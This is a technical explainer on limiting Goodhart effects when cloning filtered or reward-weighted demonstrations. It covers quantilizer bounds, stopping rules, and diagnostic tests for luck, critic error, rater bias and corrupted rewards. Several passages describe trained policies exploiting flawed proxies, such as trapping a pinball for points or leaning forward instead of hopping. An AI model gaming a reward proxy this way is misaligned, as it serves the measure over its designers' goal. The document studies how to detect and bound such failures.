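For a percentile cut-off, q is the fraction kept, so keeping the top 10% means q = 0.1. Exponential weighting has no single cut-off, but it multiplies any probability by at most the highest weight divided by the average weight. The inverse of this ratio serves as q in the bound.

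In the example where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, suppose the company weights each drive by exp(score/T). The best of 10,000 drives will typically score about 38 points above average. At T = 10, its weight is about 28 times the average, so q is about 3.5%. At T = 5, its weight is about 300 times the average, so q is about 0.3%. Halving the temperature weakens the guarantee by a factor of about ten. A larger dataset also weakens it, because the best drive will probably score higher.

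Limits on the weights restore a fixed bound on how much more likely weighting can make any example. Tang and colleagues' rescaled weights differ by a factor of at most 20, so they can't make any example more than 20 times as likely, whatever the scores.

A quantilizer guards against rare harms much better than the limit on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behind AWR's weights. A KL limit of 1 would let an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the data rise to about 16%. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence keeps the top 37% of the data and can raise that action's probability only to 2.7 in 10,000.

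### Stopping while the proxy still helps

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows roughly how far the proxy is from the true reward. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A reward is a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

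Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, for example because the probability of some action has fallen to zero, and training has to continue in a different direction. The proxy still rises along the new path, but the true reward may fall.

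Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their rule divides the gain in proxy return by the size of the change in behaviour, and stops training when the result drops below

sin(θ) × the magnitude of the proxy reward.

If the developer assumes an angle of 30 degrees between the proxy and the true reward, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half the steepest possible rate. This rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. But it stops training as soon as any reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if the true reward is still rising. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the actual angle is larger than the developer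 assumed, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule.

The underlying theorem applies to any two policies, so in principle it could also help choose a cut-off. A developer could clone the top 50% and the top 10% of drives, and prefer the stricter filter only if the proxy gain is large enough relative to the change in behaviour. This requires measuring how often each policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of work and gives noisy results outside small simulations. The developer would also need an estimate of the angle, for example from experts who judge a sample of the behaviour directly.

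### What plain imitation gives up

Defenders of selection can answer that plain imitation copies people's mistakes as often as people make them. If people brake too hard in 30% of drives, the clone will too. Rare disasters are only part of what makes a policy bad. In the example with hidden costs, even the worst case for copying the top 10% is 13 points better than copying everyone. Plain imitation also involves selection, since a company that hires experienced drivers and deletes recordings of crashes has already chosen which behaviour to copy.

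Carey tested filtered cloning on three tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the game's score, but the designer didn't want the player to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

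Programs that maximised the proxy got high proxy scores but poor true results on all three tasks, and filtered cloning beat them each time. Compared with plain cloning, keeping only the top 1% of the hopping demonstrations helped substantially, while milder filters made little difference. On the other two tasks, filtered cloning did somewhat worse than plain cloning. Pinball, one of those two, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory didn't predict where the filter would help. The pinball dataset had only 380 recordings, and a strict filter leaves few of them to learn from.

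These results support filtering on a bad proxy rather than maximising it, but they don't show that such filtering beats plain imitation. The large gains from selection in other experiments, such as Grigsby and Qi's walking task, came from rewards that measured the goal correctly.

Selection reduces the work of human review, because people need to check only the recordings that the policy will copy. In the delivery example, the top 1% is 100 drives, of which at most 10 involve skipped checks. If reviewers remove nine of those, their maximum share falls from 10% to about 1%, and the guaranteed value rises from 27 to about 71. Review works only for harms that people can recognise in a recording.

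## Finding out which error a dataset has

Chance, critic error, a wrong reward and rater bias can all produce a policy that scores well on its labels but performs badly in use. Several tests can narrow down the cause, but each one misses some errors.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) gives an example of the symptom. A language model chose a controller for a simulated two-legged walker, favouring accurate imitation in states where the next 100 recorded steps had gone well. The chosen controller's error in those states was 15% lower than a baseline's, but when run it scored 3.72 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

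Weighted imitation can fail because the network is too small, even when the labels are sound. Cetin and colleagues trained AWAC on three sets of recordings, which showed a simulated humanoid learning to stand, walk or run. AWAC learned to stand from any one set, but failed almost completely when trained on all three together. Larger networks restored its overall score on mixed data, so it makes sense to try one before investigating the labels.

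### Repeating selected actions

If a simulator can restore a saved state, a developer can repeat a selected action from that state and check whether the result recurs. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) restores the same state before each trial, takes the action, and lets one fixed policy choose the remaining actions. It then averages the gain in game score over several trials.

A winning gamble in the steady-or-gamble example has a return of 1, but repeated gambles average 0.3. Repeating the gamble would also expose the error of a critic that had valued it at 0.7. To tell luck from critic error, the developer also has to know where the label came from.

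Some regression to the mean is normal, even after a useful selection. The warning sign is that a selected action, when repeated, does no better than the usual behaviour in the same state. The gamble fails this test because 0.3 is below the state's average of 0.45.

Repeating trials cannot reveal a wrong reward, because every trial uses the same reward. It can also miss harmful actions. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) tested an agent that repairs computer networks by running it four times from each saved state. The estimated advantage was zero for all 19 actions that another method had marked as harmful. From most of the saved states, the agent either failed all four times or succeeded all four times, and a harmful action cannot lower a success rate that is already zero.

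### Shuffling the weights

Another test randomly shuffles the weights among the examples. If the real weights work no better than the shuffled ones, they contain no information the learner can use, and if they work worse, they are misleading the learner.

Tang and colleagues ran this test on AWLS, which freezes a cloned policy that turns random noise into actions. AWLS then trains a small network to adjust the noise so that the policy reproduces highly weighted actions more closely. They used four simulated tasks, in which a robot hand manipulates a laptop, a tap, a toilet or a bucket.

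| Policy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 55.2% |
| Frozen starting policy | 54.0% |
| Added network, equal weights | 55.9% |
| Added network, shuffled weights | 55.3% |
| Added network, top half of demonstrations only | 60.2% |
| Added network, soft weights (AWLS) | 62.2% |

The starting policy is slightly worse than the final clone because Tang and colleagues chose an earlier version that responded more strongly to changes in the noise.

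The shuffled run used the same starting policy, added network and set of weights as AWLS, so none of these can explain AWLS's gain of about 7 points. The gain depends on matching each weight to the right example.

But this doesn't prove that the critic rates the better action higher in each state. Shuffling across the whole dataset also separates the weights from the states, so AWLS may have done better partly because it trained more on useful states. The result also doesn't prove that the labels are free of luck or bias, because partly wrong labels can still help. And the test could not have detected a wrong reward, because the training reward and the final evaluation used the same success check.

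A stricter test would exchange weights only between similar states. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models. It changes half the labels but keeps word frequencies and question difficulty the same, so neither can explain a difference in results.

Shuffling the labels can also do harm in itself. In *ReplayLens* (2026), each of five shuffles of the training labels turned a small gain into a loss. Training with equal weights, as Tang and colleagues also did, shows whether the shuffled run is a fair baseline.

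### Comparing filters and temperatures

If soft weighting beats a filter, the filter may be discarding too much data or relying too heavily on an inaccurate ranking. Tang and colleagues suggest both explanations for AWLS's 2-point lead. But each success rate comes from 240 test episodes, which gives the difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Their filter also ranked whole demonstrations by average advantage, while the soft weights applied to individual actions. This difference can affect performance. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) found that relying only on high-return trajectories could sharply reduce performance on data of widely varying quality. Selecting individual states kept a broader range of data and reduced the problem. A cleaner comparison would filter individual actions and include a random subset of the same size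 to measure the effect of having less data.

A sweep trains policies at several cut-offs or temperatures and measures how well each one performs when run. Tang and colleagues varied β, the inverse of the temperature, with and without rescaling the advantages. The success rates are approximate.

| β | Rescaled advantages | Raw advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 45.0% |
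| 10 | 58.5% | 37.0% |

Both columns rise and then fall. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the actions within a batch, so a wrong ranking is unlikely to explain the gap between the columns. The gap more likely arises because raw advantages put too much weight on a few examples.

If performance rises and then falls as selection becomes stricter, the labels are often useful for moderate selection but not for strict selection. The reason could be lucky outcomes, critic noise or a proxy that fails at extreme values, but even perfect labels can produce this pattern if strict selection leaves too little data. If performance falls as soon as selection begins, the labels probably favour worse actions overall.

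### Checking the critic against known quality

A developer who has some demonstrations of known quality can check whether the critic ranks them correctly. For the same four tasks, Tang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and noisy demonstrations. They made the noisy ones by adding drifting random errors to an expert's actions, which lowered the expert's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. The critic learned only from task success, without labels showing which demonstrations were noisy.

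| Task | Average rescaled advantage, clean | Average rescaled advantage, noisy | Chance that a clean action ranks above a noisy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.66 | 0.39 | 89% |
| Tap | 0.63 | 0.39 | 86% |
| Toilet | 0.66 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Bucket | 0.65 | 0.40 | 85% |

At β = 3, these averages give clean actions about 2.3 times the weight of noisy ones. The critic's advantages also correlated with the demonstrations' returns (0.46 to 0.56), but this is weaker evidence because the critic had trained on the same reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that random errors don't reproduce human faults such as pauses and indirect routes.

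They therefore also reviewed every step of 70 real demonstrations in which people steered a robot to insert a tube. They marked the faulty steps and counted how many had an advantage below their demonstration's median. If the critic could not detect faults, about half of the faulty steps would fall below the median.

| Fault | Steps marked | Below the median advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 978 | 64.0% |
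| Hesitation | 484 | 71.3% |
| Jerky movement | 294 | 50.7% |

The critic detected some wasted time but not jerkiness, probably because earlier success earns a higher discounted return while smooth movement earns nothing extra. If smoothness matters, a more accurate critic for the same reward would not solve the problem.

On the real robots, AWLS succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts over five tasks, compared with 45 for the frozen clone. On tube insertion, AWLS succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the clone in 11. Tang and colleagues report no shuffled-weight test on the real robots, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the critic's ranking.

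Comparing a critic's scores with a reliable teacher's choices can also reveal critic errors. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) examined a simulated cancer treatment in which a rule-based teacher cured the patient but a policy trained with a critic did not. The critic scored the failing policy's dose higher than the teacher's in 96% of the states in the teacher's course of treatment.

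This is strong evidence of a problem, but it doesn't prove that the critic is wrong. This kind of critic estimates what happens if its own policy takes over after the next action, and the teacher's dose might really be worse if the failing policy chose all the later doses. The developer should also compare the total rewards of the two treatments, because if the teacher cures the patient but earns less reward, the reward is wrong.

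### Adding noise to the critic

Adding random errors of known size to a critic's values shows how much the policy depends on their accuracy. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) tried this with several ways of adjusting a cloned policy in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*. A policy that always took the critic's highest-valued action moved far from the clone almost immediately. A policy that combined the clone with a model trained without the critic stayed close to the clone, but this combination was less stable when the added model came from the critic.

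If adding noise to a critic's values has no effect, the critic may still be wrong. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) tested a program that uses a critic to decide when to hand control to a base policy. The program reached its goal in every trial, and its performance dropped clearly only when the noise was 200 times the critic's decision threshold. This shows that the program tolerates critic errors, but it doesn't show whether the critic's original values were right.

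The noise should be on the scale of the differences in value between actions, which may be much smaller than the overall range of values. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) uses a critic to find states where small mistakes do a lot of harm, then disturbs the policy there. In a tap-turning task, noise of 1% of the values' overall spread was almost as large as the differences the critic had to detect. With this noise, the disturbances lowered the success rate by 9 points instead of 13, so the critic was worse at finding the important states.

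Adding equal noise to every action can also fail to reveal how exponential weighting favours actions with uncertain values, so the developer should also try adding more noise to rare actions.

### Measuring how far the policy moved

If a policy trained on successes barely differs from plain cloning, the labels have had little effect. Russo measures the difference on successful runs held out from training. The measure is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, computed over all possible actions at each state, summed over each run and averaged across runs. Using only the recorded actions would bias the result, because those actions come from successful runs.

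For exact success conditioning, this number equals the predicted relative improvement on the chosen success label, so the developer can estimate the improvement without running the new policy. In the steady-or-gamble example, the number is 0.11 with a faithful label and 1 when success means a return above 0.8. Conditioning on the stricter label doubles the share of runs that pass it, from 15% to 30%, but lowers the policy's true value from 0.45 to 0.30.

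A large change therefore doesn't show whether the policy got better or worse. A small change may mean that the actions are about equally good, that the label doesn't distinguish them, or, as Bonetta and colleagues describe, that the critic hasn't learned anything useful yet. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

### Hiding outcomes from raters

To check for outcome bias, a developer can have raters rescore a sample of demonstrations without seeing the results. If successful gambles no longer score higher than failed ones, the original raters were probably reacting to luck, unless the result revealed something about the action that the recording doesn't show.

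This test misses biases that don't depend on the outcome, such as a shared dislike of an unusual but effective technique.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a supplier provides the 100 steady-or-gamble demonstrations with a score for each, but doesn't explain how it produced the scores. A developer clones the top 15%. The resulting policy always gambles and earns 0.30, while plain cloning earns 0.45.

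At least four explanations fit. The scores may be the observed returns, or ratings that give half their weight to the outcome. A critic may have valued every gamble at 0.7, or a faulty sensor may have recorded a return of 0.7 for every gamble. Shuffling the scores before filtering brings the average result back to 0.45 in all four cases, so this test shows that the scores are causing the harm but not which explanation is right.

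The developer then tries a milder filter, repeats the gamble many times and asks the supplier to rescore the gambles with their outcomes hidden.

| Policy's value with top 65% kept | Highest original score for a gamble | Average recorded return when repeated | Score with outcome hidden | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.30 | None possible | Chance |
| 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Outcome bias |
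| 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Critic error |
| 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Wrong reward |

The milder filter helps when the scores depend on the outcome, because it removes only losing gambles. When every gamble has the same inflated score, the filter removes steady actions instead. In that case, repeating the gamble shows whether the critic or the sensor is wrong, because only a faulty sensor keeps reporting 0.7.

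Real datasets can contain several errors at once. Suppose a selected action has a score of 1. When the action is repeated, its recorded return averages 0.5, but its true return is 0.3. Luck, rater bias or critic error accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.5, and the wrong reward accounts for the drop from 0.5 to 0.3.

### Rewards that are wrong everywhere

No offline test can detect a reward that is wrong in the same way everywhere. If the sensor always records 0.7 for a gamble, the data look the same as they would if gambles really were worth 0.7. Testing the trained policy with the same sensor would also give 0.7.

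*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a general version of this result. Without some assumption about how rewards can be wrong, no policy can do well in every situation that fits the observed rewards. In one of its examples, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. The robot can't determine from the observed rewards alone whether the false reward is this one or the one for another activity, such as baking cakes.

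Stronger assumptions make some errors detectable. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers false rewards that differ sharply from the rewards in similar states. A single faulty reading may stand out this way, but a sensor that overvalues every gamble by the same amount produces no spike. To find that error, the developer needs an independent measure of the true goal, such as a record of what each gamble paid.
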